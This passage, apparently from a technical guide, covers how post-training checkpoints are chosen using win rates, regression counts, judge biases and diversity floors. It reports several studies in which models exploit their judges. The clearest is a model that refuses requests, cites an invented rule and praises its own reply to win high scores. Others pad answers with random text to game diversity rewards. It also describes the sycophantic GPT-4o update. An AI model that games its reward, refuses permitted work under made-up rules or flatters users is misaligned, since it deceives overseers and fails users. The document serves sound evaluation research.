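The more classes a developer examines, the more likely one is to look bad by chance. Suppose the 800 prompts form 20 classes of 40, and the checkpoint is exactly as good as the anchor on all of them. If the developer investigates every class whose result falls in the lowest 2.5 percent of those expected by chance, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent.

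A threshold of 0.25 percent per class would lower that probability to about 5 percent. But a class of 40 prompts would then raise an alarm only if its win rate fell below about 28 percent, and a class with a true win rate of 35 percent would raise one only about one time in six. With four classes of 200 prompts each, the equivalent cutoff is a win rate of about 42 percent, and a class with a true win rate of 35 percent would almost always raise an alarm. A few large classes, chosen before the run, are therefore better than many small ones. The developer can retest any class that raises an alarm on new prompts.

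### Counting wins that became losses

Losses can also be scattered across prompt classes. To find them, the developer compares each checkpoint, old and new, against the same anchor on the same prompts, then groups the prompts by their pair of results.

| | New checkpoint wins | New checkpoint loses |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint won | 336 | 80 |
| Old checkpoint lost | 96 | 288 |

The win rate rises from 52 to 54 percent, a net gain of 16 prompts, but the result changed on 176, with 96 failures becoming successes (recoveries) and 80 successes becoming failures (regressions). *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which studies prompt revisions, reports recoveries, regressions and their total (churn) alongside the net difference. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the negative flip rate, the share of the old model's successes that became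 failures. Here it is 80 out of 416, or 19 percent.

McNemar's test, a standard paired comparison, uses only the prompts whose result changed. If the checkpoints were equally good, each of the 176 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The gain of 16 would then have a standard error of √176, or about 13, so the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance.

Many of the 80 losses could also be due to chance. Suppose a checkpoint has a 90 percent chance of winning on each prompt in half of the set and a 10 percent chance on each of the rest. If the developer evaluates it twice with newly sampled answers, about 72 of the 800 prompts will go from a win to a loss, although the model has not changed. As with pass@k, the developer can estimate this noise by evaluating the old checkpoint twice. Greedy decoding would remove the noise from sampling, but it would test only one answer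 per prompt.

The developer can still use the list of lost prompts to find a kind of request that nobody had defined as a class. If 30 of the 80 ask for a table, the developer can write new prompts that ask for tables and test both checkpoints on them. Repeating the test on the original 80 would be misleading, because the developer picked only prompts on which the new checkpoint had lost.

### Item-level losses in post-training

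Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, applied this kind of count to almost 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of training. They used 12 public benchmarks, mostly of multiple-choice questions, and counted an answer that went from right to wrong as forgetting. A model can guess a multiple-choice answer correctly and later guess wrongly, so they subtracted the losses that guessing would produce:

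losses from guessing = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

where k is the number of options. The first factor estimates how many questions the earlier model got right by luck. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions rises from 60 to 70 percent, while 12 percent of the questions go from right to wrong and 22 percent go from wrong to right. Guessing accounts for 0.4 / 3 × 0.3, or 4 percent of the questions. The model has therefore lost 8 percent of the answers, although its average rose by ten points.

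| Training | Answers lost | Answers gained |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Few |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Low to moderate, with spikes in culture and knowledge | Moderate, mostly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Low to moderate, with spikes in culture and knowledge | Moderate to large, mostly in mathematics and logic |
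| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Few | Few |
| The same, with much more data | Mixed | Mixed |

Larger models generally lost less. Harmon and colleagues consider these losses much smaller than earlier research on sequential training would suggest. But the losses were concentrated outside mathematics and code, so a developer who tracked only those two areas would miss most of them.

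A model can still know the answer to a question it starts getting wrong. Some of the models trained on code reasoning, for example, put their answers inside Python code or replied with a number when the question asked for a letter. The correction also assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. A model that gets a question right 70 percent of the time does neither, and at the study's sampling temperature of 0.6 it could appear to forget the answer by chance. The study measured losses in accuracy, so its results do not show how often a judge's verdict on an open-ended answer gets worse.

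The same pattern appears when a developer replaces a judge with a newer version. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared language models that grade search results. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better on average than version 3.1, but it misgraded 5.7 percent of the instances that the older version had graded correctly. If a developer updates the judge during a run, some prompts will go from win to loss for reasons unrelated to the checkpoint.

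### What judges favour

A second kind of hidden regression occurs when the judge favors something that users do not. One old problem is that judges tend to prefer long answers. In 2024, AlpacaEval added a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. That year, researchers also showed that a model could win most of AlpacaEval's comparisons by answering every prompt with the same specially constructed text.

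In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separately measured tastes for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. They used a language model to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of these features. People judged 100 pairs per feature, with three judgements per pair.

The three language-model judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preferred the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. The judges also differed widely from people on length and vagueness. Across all five features, reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. They disagreed least on lists, at about 15 percent, because people often preferred lists too. A strong preference for a feature is therefore not a fault in itself. The judges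 in this study are older models, so these gaps may differ in size for current ones.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the pattern to human preference data. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, when only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. If a starting model uses lists half the time and the answers do not otherwise differ in reward, the formula for the RLHF optimum at a β of 0.1 gives a model that uses lists 99.8 percent of the time. Raters' preference for typical phrasing also makes answers less varied.

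A single verdict also combines several qualities. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) had a judge assess factuality, conciseness, safety and proactivity separately, and measured diversity without a judge. They caution that higher win rates in earlier work may reflect style or conciseness rather than factual accuracy. Their judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with human experts on 98.4 percent of comparisons for safety, 77.6 percent for factuality and 63.2 percent for conciseness. A developer who saw only the 81 percent average would trust the judge too much on conciseness, where a preference for long answers does the most damage.

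### Reasoning judges in actual training

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit. They treated the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its ratings, some with reasoning and some without. They then trained three small models with RL for up to 1,200 steps, using each judge as the reward, and had gpt-oss-120b rate the results.

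With the judges that did not reason, the models' reward rose towards the maximum of 9 while the gold-standard rating eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. With the main reasoning judges, the gold-standard rating rose too, much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

But the improvement was false for the best-scoring model, which was trained from Llama 3.1 8B. In all 100 outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected, the model declined the request, cited an invented rule as the reason, and praised its own reply. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as judge, it scored 89.6 percent against Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 85.2 percent for Gemini 2.5. A developer who chose checkpoints by this win rate would have chosen a model that did not write the requested texts.

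Changing the judge's instructions did not solve the problem, even when Liu and colleagues targeted this trick. A judge's agreement with the gold standard on fixed data also did not predict whether it was safe to train against. A non-reasoning judge with detailed scoring criteria had an agreement of 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge's 89.3, but models still learned to exploit the non-reasoning judge.

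### Why a stock style affects both measures

Liu and colleagues counted one behaviour across 100 outputs, which is informal evidence of lost variety. Training magnifies small preferences, so a style that the judge slightly favours spreads and makes the answers more alike.

Suppose answers in the favoured style win 60 percent of the time and all others win 50 percent. If the style's share is the same on every prompt, the win rate and the repetition grow like this:

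| Share of answers in the style | Win rate | Pairs of answers that both use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 1% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 9% |
| 60% | 56.0% | 36% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 81% |

The win rate rises in proportion to the share of answers that use the style, while the number of pairs in which both answers use it rises with the square of that share. A diversity measure that averages over pairs will therefore barely move while the style is uncommon. By the time it clearly falls, the model may already use the style in a third of its answers. The measure can still fall long before users complain, but counting common openings and phrases would reveal the style sooner. If 10 percent of answers use the style, a sample of 4,000 would include about 400 examples.

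### Evidence for diversity as a warning

The most direct support comes from *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which measured repeated word sequences in stories by Qwen3-4B. The repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after RL with a judge applying a list of criteria, and some of those stories contained stray garbled text. The score fell to 7.52 after training with the paper's own method, which uses pairwise comparisons and a gradual curriculum, so training against a judge does not always increase repetition. The scores come from finished models, so they do not show whether repetition rose before quality fell.

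A judge not used in training gives a more specific warning. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model's training score on medical questions and a separate gold score rose together until about step 240. The gold score then fell from its peak of 31.2 percent while the training score climbed to 72 percent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, likewise identifies reward exploitation by the gap between the reward and an independent measure of quality. It lists a collapse in the model's randomness as a separate failure with different causes and remedies, so diversity can fall without any exploitation of the judge.

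An independent judge is not always enough. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 gave high scores to the false improvement. Embedding distance and phrase counts do not depend on a judge's preferences, so using them to measure diversity might have revealed the problem that both judges missed. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

Some forms of exploitation leave diversity unchanged or increase it. *Writing-Zero* (2025) found that the average response length of its creative-writing models rose from 1,251 after SFT to 1,872 after RL with an ordinary reward model, while the length of the self-justification added to the text rose from 125 to 417. *RLMR* (2025) also found that training on a writing reward alone produced the highest reward but much longer answers and weaker adherence to instructions. The added length alone could raise a lexical diversity score in such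 a run, so answer length and an instruction-following test would be better warnings.

A model can also exploit a diversity score. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* describes a run on school mathematics problems that rewarded both correct final answers and variety. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add random text, which made its responses more diverse. When the reward also required the response to resemble the question, the model added text superficially related to the question. This did not happen when a reward model assessed the whole response.

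### Warnings that come earlier

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted before RL which of a judge's weaknesses a model would exploit first. The judges checked mathematics answers against a reference but sometimes accepted nearly empty stock replies. For each kind of reply, Lyu and colleagues multiplied the share of the model's answers that used it by the share of such replies the judge accepted.

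A reply that makes up 2 percent of answers and fools the judge 60 percent of the time earns about three rewards in a training step of 256 answers. One that makes up 1 percent and fools the judge 90 percent of the time earns about 2.3, so the model is likely to exploit the more common reply first. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the reply with the highest product of frequency and acceptance rate. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first exploited reply in six of those 12 runs.

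Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts. GRPO compares each answer with seven others to the same prompt, and on a hard prompt a false success is often the only success in its group. Its advantage is then about 2.5, versus 0.5 if six of the eight answers succeed. An average over easy and hard prompts could hide the start of exploitation, so dividing prompts by difficulty is useful. Lyu and colleagues had added the stock replies to the SFT data because the original model almost never produced them. Their results show which weakness a model exploits first, but not how often ordinary training leads to exploitation.

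Another early signal comes from direct probes of the model. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), some checkpoints with high probe scores exploited the reward less than 5 percent of the time, but twenty steps later their rate was 37 percent. Checkpoints with low probe scores that already exploited it 15 to 30 percent of the time reached only 25 percent. None of these studies compares its own signal with a diversity measure on the same run, so the evidence supports treating a fall in diversity as a reason to read the answers, but not as proof that the model is exploiting the judge.

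### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Real users' preferences can hide a regression too. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

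The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

| Check before release | Result |
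|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model was slightly "off", and some were concerned about its tone and style |
| Release test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. It changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and the next day began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

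In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

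A diversity measure might not have caught this change in behaviour. A model can agree with every user in different words. If one user praises a plan and another criticises it, a sycophantic model will give them opposite answers, which could even raise diversity across prompts. If an earlier checkpoint disagreed with a user in all sixteen replies and a later one agreed in all sixteen, the entropy over positions would be zero for both.

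A more suitable test is to ask the model each question twice, with the user stating a different opinion each time, and count how often the model's position changes to match the user's. The developer can run this test on every checkpoint and compare the counts.

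## Setting and applying a stopping rule

A developer who measures diversity and coverage alongside the win rate has several scores for each checkpoint. The best checkpoint on one score is often not the best on another, so the developer needs a rule for choosing between them.

This invented example has five checkpoints from one DPO run. Checkpoint 1 is the SFT model the run started from and also the anchor, so its win rate is 50 percent. The win rates come from 800 prompts. The Vendi Scores come from 200 separate creative prompts, with the same number of acceptable answers per prompt for every checkpoint.

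| Checkpoint | Win rate | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6.5 |
| 2 | 61% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 66% | 4.2 |
| 4 | 68% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 68.5% | 2.3 |

Checkpoint 5 has the highest win rate, but it leads checkpoint 4 by half a point, or four prompts. If the two checkpoints' results have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the difference has a standard error of 1.6 points and a 95 percent interval from −2.7 to 3.7. A half-point lead would need about 33,000 prompts to reach 1.96 standard errors. The fall in the Vendi Score from 2.9 to 2.3 is much more certain. If the change has a standard deviation of 1.4 across prompts, the fall is six times its standard error of 1.4 / √200, or about 0.1.

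Different rules lead to different choices:

| Rule | Checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Highest win rate | 5 |
| Decide by hand | Probably 3 or 4 |
| Keep those that no other beats on both measures | All five remain |
| Highest win rate with a Vendi Score of at least 3.9 | 3 |
| Win rate plus 1 point per unit of Vendi Score | 4 |
| Win rate plus 3 points per unit of Vendi Score | 3 |
| Win rate multiplied by Vendi Score | 1 |

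### Deciding by hand

A developer can report the win rate and the diversity score, read some of the answers, and then decide whether to stop training. This suits a first run, when nobody yet knows how varied answers with a Vendi Score of 4 seem to a reader. People also notice problems that no score measures, as OpenAI's testers did before the GPT-4o update.

OpenAI released that update anyway. Without an agreed threshold, it is easy to set aside a vague worry when the headline number is good. Two developers could also look at the same table, one choosing checkpoint 3 and the other checkpoint 4, and have no way to settle the disagreement.

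### Keeping checkpoints that no other beats

Under this rule, the developer discards a checkpoint only if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The rule needs no threshold or weight, and it never removes a checkpoint that somebody could reasonably prefer. In the example it removes nothing, because every rise in win rate comes with a fall in the Vendi Score. It is more useful for comparing runs with different training recipes, where one run may be better on both measures.

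The developer can shorten the list by treating win rates within error of each other as ties. Checkpoint 5 then drops out because checkpoint 4 ties with it and is more varied. Checkpoint 4 also drops out, because its two-point lead over checkpoint 3 is only 1.2 standard errors. Checkpoint 3 leads checkpoint 2 by 2.9 standard errors, so both stay. However, the shortened list depends on how precisely the developer measures the win rate, and a noisier measurement favours earlier checkpoints for no good reason. With 100 prompts instead of 800, checkpoints 2 and 3 would also tie, and checkpoint 3 would drop out.

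Each checkpoint here has one pair of scores, measured at a single temperature. Wang and colleagues compare whole curves, using the area under each curve and the share of the best combined curve that it supplies. A checkpoint that no other beats at one temperature may lose to another checkpoint after that one's temperature is adjusted, but testing five temperatures takes five times as many answers.

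### Maximizing win rate above a floor

The developer sets a minimum diversity or coverage score and chooses the checkpoint with the highest win rate among those that reach it. With a minimum of 3.9, which is 60 percent of checkpoint 1's Vendi Score, checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 qualify, and the developer chooses checkpoint 3 because it has the highest win rate of the three.

A minimum diversity score makes sense if variety matters a great deal below some level and much less above it. It also suits a team that can agree on a minimum but not on how many points of win rate a unit of variety is worth. Setting a separate minimum for each kind of prompt prevents more varied stories from making up for missing political views. A higher diversity score brings no benefit once a checkpoint has passed, so there is less incentive to raise the score with odd text.

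A developer who believes that most lost variety was error can accept a floor computed on acceptable answers, because removing errors would not trigger it. The objection from those who favour win rate alone is harder to answer. If users read one answer and never compare it with what others received, the floor lowers apparent win rate by two and a half points without benefiting them, so the case for a floor needs evidence that users benefit from variety.

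Floors also separate checkpoints that hardly differ, so that one with a Vendi Score of 3.95 passes while one with 3.85 fails. Among the checkpoints that pass, only win rate counts, so one with a win rate of 66.1 percent and a Vendi Score of 4.0 would beat one with 66.0 percent and 6.0. The developer can fix this second problem with a tie-break, choosing the checkpoint with the most varied outputs among those that pass and have win rates within error of the best.

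### Using a weighted score

A weighted score adds the win rate to the Vendi Score multiplied by a weight. It has no sharp cutoff and always produces a ranking. It is the best rule if the developer knows how much each measure is worth, for example from an experiment on how often users return. Otherwise, the choice of weight decides the outcome. In this example, every checkpoint wins at some weight:

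| Points of win rate per unit of Vendi Score | Winner |
|---|---|
| Below 0.83 | 5 |
| 0.83 to 1.54 | 4 |
| 1.54 to 5.56 | 3 |
| 5.56 to 7.86 | 2 |
| Above 7.86 | 1 |

Rescaling both measures to run from 0 to 1 still sets a weight implicitly, and that weight depends on which checkpoints are included. With all five checkpoints, equal weights after rescaling amount to 4.4 points per unit. If the developer leaves out checkpoint 1, they amount to 2.7. Multiplying the two scores also implies a weight, since it treats a one percent change in either as equally important. This method selects checkpoint 1, which has had no preference tuning.

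### How to set the floors

Each class of prompt needs its own measure and its own comparison point. The floors in this table are examples, not recommended values.

| Prompt class | Measure | Compared with | Example floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | Pass@16 | SFT checkpoint | No more than 3 points lower |
| Many good answers | Vendi Score of acceptable answers | SFT checkpoint | At least 60% of its score |
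| People disagree | Share of listed viewpoints expressed | The list | At least 80% |

The SFT checkpoint is the natural comparison for deciding when to stop preference tuning. A second minimum threshold, set relative to the base model's acceptable answers, reveals diversity or coverage already lost during SFT.

Readers can help set the floor for the Vendi Score. The developer takes varied sets of stories from the SFT checkpoint, replaces more and more of the stories with retellings of others in the set, and asks readers when the repetition starts to bother them. The score at that point is a reasonable choice.

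The allowed loss has to be larger than the measurement error. If the measured difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 0.1 and the developer allows a loss of 0.1, a checkpoint that has lost nothing will fail 16 percent of the time.

A stricter version passes a checkpoint only if the whole 95 percent interval is above the floor. For checkpoint 3, the developer takes each prompt's score and subtracts 60 percent of the SFT checkpoint's score on the same prompt. The average is 4.2 − 3.9 = 0.3. If its standard error is 0.1, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5, so checkpoint 3 passes. Under this version, an unchanged checkpoint has a 95 percent chance of passing only if the allowed loss is at least 3.6 standard errors.

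As with prompt classes, adding floors raises the chance of a false alarm. If a good checkpoint has a 5 percent chance of failing each of three independent floors, it has a 14 percent chance of failing at least one.

Before the run, the developer should write down the prompts, sampling settings, measures, quality cutoff and floors, and what will happen if no checkpoint passes. Otherwise the developer can too easily lower a floor from 3.9 to 2.8 after seeing that checkpoint 4 has the higher win rate.

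Pass marks can also settle a close comparison, as the workload tests did for *Paritok-4B*. The final checkpoint had the best text-overlap scores, but it did not pass all the tests, and it compressed text more at a setting meant to compress it less.

### The error from picking the best

Suppose ten checkpoints have the same true win rate, each measurement has a standard error of 1.65 points, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The highest measured win rate will be about 1.8 points too high on average, or about 2.2 points too high with twenty checkpoints. Testing more checkpoints also raises the chance that at least one passes a floor by luck. If ten checkpoints are exactly at the floor and each has a 2.5 percent chance of passing the stricter test, at least one will pass up to 22 percent of the time.

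Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this error on 75 SFT runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. They split the test questions in half, chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the run's final checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

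They also used a separate validation set to choose checkpoints, then tested those checkpoints on new questions. Across 60 mathematics runs, increasing the validation set from 32 to about 310 examples improved the chosen checkpoint's accuracy by 0.32 points. Even then, it beat the final checkpoint by only 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35. On commonsense questions, going from 32 to 1,024 examples improved accuracy by 0.87 points, but the chosen checkpoint's lead over the final one was still within error.

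These are accuracy scores from SFT, so they may not carry over to judged win rates. But they suggest that rejecting the top-scoring checkpoint because it falls below a floor may sacrifice less performance than the scores imply. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of SFT data for agents, likewise found that neighbouring checkpoints often differed by less than their confidence intervals, even on 3,000 questions.

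The remedy is a held-out prompt set that the developer uses only after choosing a checkpoint. In the example, the developer would choose checkpoint 3 using the original prompts, then test checkpoints 1 and 3 on 800 new ordinary prompts and 200 new creative ones. Suppose checkpoint 3 now has a win rate of 65.2 percent and a Vendi Score of 4.1, compared with 6.4 for checkpoint 1. Checkpoint 3 still passes, and the developer should report 65.2 percent instead of 66. If it failed, the developer would need new prompts for each further attempt, because trying other checkpoints on the same held-out set until one passed would reintroduce the error.

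*PragReST* is a good example of fixing a selection procedure in advance. It generated a new set of questions, drew a fixed sample of 100 from each category, and removed any that also appeared in the training data. It graded every checkpoint on the same questions and did not use the final test benchmarks to choose among them.

A developer can also use a floor to end a run early. One low score may be due to chance, so it is safer to stop after two scores in a row below the floor and then choose among the saved checkpoints that passed.

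### What the measurements cost

The estimate below assumes that the win rate uses one answer per prompt, judged in both orders, and that each creative prompt gets sixteen answers, each rated separately for quality. Checkpoint 1 needs no judge comparisons because it is the anchor.

| Step | Answers generated | Judge comparisons | Quality ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rates, five checkpoints | 4,000 | 6,400 | – |
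| Diversity, five checkpoints | 16,000 | – | 16,000 |
| Held-out win rate | 1,600 | 1,600 | – |
| Held-out diversity | 6,400 | – | 6,400 |
| Total | 28,000 | 8,000 | 22,400 |

Measuring win rates alone would take 5,600 answers. Adding the diversity check raises the total to 28,000 answers, or 14 million tokens at 500 tokens per answer. The quality ratings outnumber the comparisons, but a small reward model can provide the ratings. Floors for other prompt classes would require more computation.

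The developer can measure diversity for fewer checkpoints by starting with checkpoint 1 and then working down from the highest win rate. The rule selects the first checkpoint to pass, so in the example the developer would not need to measure checkpoint 2's diversity.

### Published tests of stopping rules

The most direct test is of how long to run SFT before RL. Li et al. (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, report that stopping based on diversity worked better on mathematics than stopping based on performance. They found that the SFT checkpoint with the best evaluation score was often not the best starting point for RL, which they attribute to the model moving too far from the base model's distribution. Their more detailed method, which works on tokens and short sequences, did better still.

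In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested which measure of an SFT checkpoint best predicts its accuracy after RL. They trained hundreds of models and evaluated them on seven mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and accuracy after RL, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
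|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | 0.98 |

This is good evidence for choosing a checkpoint by coverage when it will go on to RL with checkable answers. Validation loss did about as well in the first two rows, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.90, but Kang and colleagues could not use it to compare different datasets. They also took the best result from several RL runs and checkpoints, so the final scores include some luck.

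*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* also used pass@k to choose an SFT checkpoint, but it provides weaker support. The probabilities computed by the training and generation software differed about five times as much for the later checkpoint, which broke down in RL. The paper attributes the failure to this mismatch, and the mismatch to overfitting to the teacher rather than to a loss of variety.

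None of these studies tested preference tuning with a judge's win rate. No published study appears to have selected checkpoints by win rate from the same run, with and without a diversity floor, and compared the results. The case for using floors in preference tuning therefore depends on reasoning and on measurements of finished models.

### How the check can fail

Training a model directly on a diversity measure can make the measure useless. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an RL reward that multiplied quality by the share of an answer's four-token sequences that appeared in no other answer to the prompt. On mathematics problems, the model often added text in another language or comments about the problem's difficulty. Its average pass@1 was 22.5 percent, versus 23.4 percent for ordinary RL.

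Choosing among five checkpoints optimizes the diversity measure much less than training on it does. But a developer who changes the recipe and reruns training until a checkpoint passes is also optimizing the measure. Keeping one diversity measure out of both training and tuning provides an independent check. Reading a sample of answers should also reveal stray text.

A checkpoint can pass one measure and fail another. When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary RL, its lexical diversity barely changed, from 93.9 to 92.8 percent, while the number of distinct answers out of ten fell from 5.28 to 2.08. In a 70-billion-parameter model, lexical diversity rose from 91.7 to 94.6 percent while distinct answers fell from 2.95 to 2.31. Both models would have passed a test that only set a minimum for lexical diversity. The developer should therefore require a checkpoint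 to pass every chosen measure.

A model may also lose diversity before the stage that the developer is monitoring. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 would have failed a floor set at half the base model's Vendi Score on story prompts before DPO began, and no choice of DPO checkpoint could have fixed that. The final model would still have passed a floor set at 60 percent of the SFT checkpoint's score. Developers can catch the problem in time by checking the SFT checkpoint against the base model before preference tuning starts.

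### What to do after a failed check

The developer should first repeat the measurement on new samples and check whether the model still gives the missing answers when asked for them. If an earlier checkpoint from the same stage passes, the developer can use it without further training. Otherwise, the remedy depends on which stage caused the loss.

#### Broader SFT data

If diversity fell during SFT, the training examples are the first thing to change. Karouzos and colleagues reported that the second round of SFT in Olmo 3 recovered a median of 40 percent of the diversity lost in the first, but their comparison did not isolate the effect of broader data.

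*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* reports a better-controlled comparison. Two equally large sets of worked solutions were drawn from the same pool, one with varied lines of reasoning and the other with similar ones, and each was used to train Olmo 3 7B. After the same RL, the model trained on varied solutions scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8 for kinds of problem absent from SFT. It solved 1,133 questions that the other model missed, while the reverse was true of 53. These results show a gain in coverage on checkable problems but don't include a judged win rate.

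Springer and colleagues propose a more fundamental change, adding labels for topic and other features to the pretraining documents so that the model learns to write a label before the text. During SFT, the model still sees the labels but is not trained to choose them, which preserves the range it learned in pretraining. On stories, this closed about 85 percent of the diversity gap between a 2.5-billion-parameter base model and its SFT version. Because the method requires changes to pretraining, it is an option for the next model.

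#### Rewarding variety in preference tuning and RL

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) is a version of DPO that changes how the developer picks the training pairs. For each prompt, the preferred answer is the most unusual of the high-quality ones, and the rejected answer is the least unusual of the low-quality ones. Another option is the method of Slocum and colleagues, which controls the spread of answers with a separate penalty.

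For RL, Li and colleagues developed DARLING, which multiplies an answer's quality by the share of other answers to the prompt that differ from it in meaning. A classifier identifies which answers differ. Suppose a model writes eight stories. Six tell the same good story, one tells a different good story, and one is nonsense. The good stories each have a quality of 0.8, and the nonsense has 0.1.

| Answer | Quality | Share of others that differ | Product | Sum |
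|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated story | 0.8 | 2/7 | 0.23 | 1.09 |
| Different good story | 0.8 | 7/7 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Nonsense | 0.1 | 7/7 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

Multiplying the two scores gives the nonsense the lowest reward, while adding them gives it slightly more than the repeated story. The difference was smaller in practice. When Li and colleagues rescaled the scores and added them, the 8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 53.2 percent, compared with 55.2 percent for multiplication, and gave nearly as many distinct answers.

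The results include both win rates and diversity, so a diversity floor can be applied to them. The win rates are length-adjusted and come from AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as judge. Diversity is the number of distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench.

| Training | 8B: win rate | 8B: distinct answers | 70B: win rate | 70B: distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
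| Ordinary RL (GRPO) | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 | – | – |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely answers | 45.6% | 3.53 | 69.5% | 3.15 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

If the floor is set at 80 percent of the starting model's distinct answers, which is 4.2 for the smaller model, only DivPO and DARLING pass. Choosing DARLING meets the floor without any loss in win rate. If DARLING were not available, meeting the floor would mean choosing DivPO over GRPO and giving up 5.2 points of win rate.

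Part of DARLING's lead in win rate comes from removing a step in GRPO that divides rewards by their standard deviation. When Li and colleagues also removed this step from ordinary GRPO, the smaller model's win rate rose to 52.6 percent. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, this modified GRPO scored 68.1 percent and DARLING scored 68.8, a difference well within error. But the modified GRPO still gave only 2.28 distinct answers, so DARLING's gain in variety comes from the diversity reward.

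DARLING's gain on NoveltyBench needs an independent check, because the classifier used in training learned from the same human labels as the classifier that counts distinct answers on the benchmark. The mathematics results provide that check. DARLING raised pass@128 over GRPO by 7.6 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 10.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model, and pass@1 also rose.

In one less reassuring printed example, a user asks for a single suggestion of where to shop for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a list of reasons. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, but the user had asked for no reasons. A developer using DARLING should therefore track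 instruction-following as well.

#### Mixing two models at generation

If retraining is not possible, the developer can combine the finished model with its base model during generation. In BACo, a method by Wang and colleagues, a simple rule determines which model supplies each token. One version uses the base model when that model's most likely token has a probability below a set threshold, since several continuations are then plausible. It uses the finished model for function words such as "and" or "if", which helps keep the text coherent. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text and the answers are more varied.

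Wang and colleagues report a 21.3 percent joint improvement in diversity and quality over the strongest competing methods that need no retraining, and human ratings supported this result. However, the developer has to run two models, and must repeat the safety tests because the base model has had no safety training.

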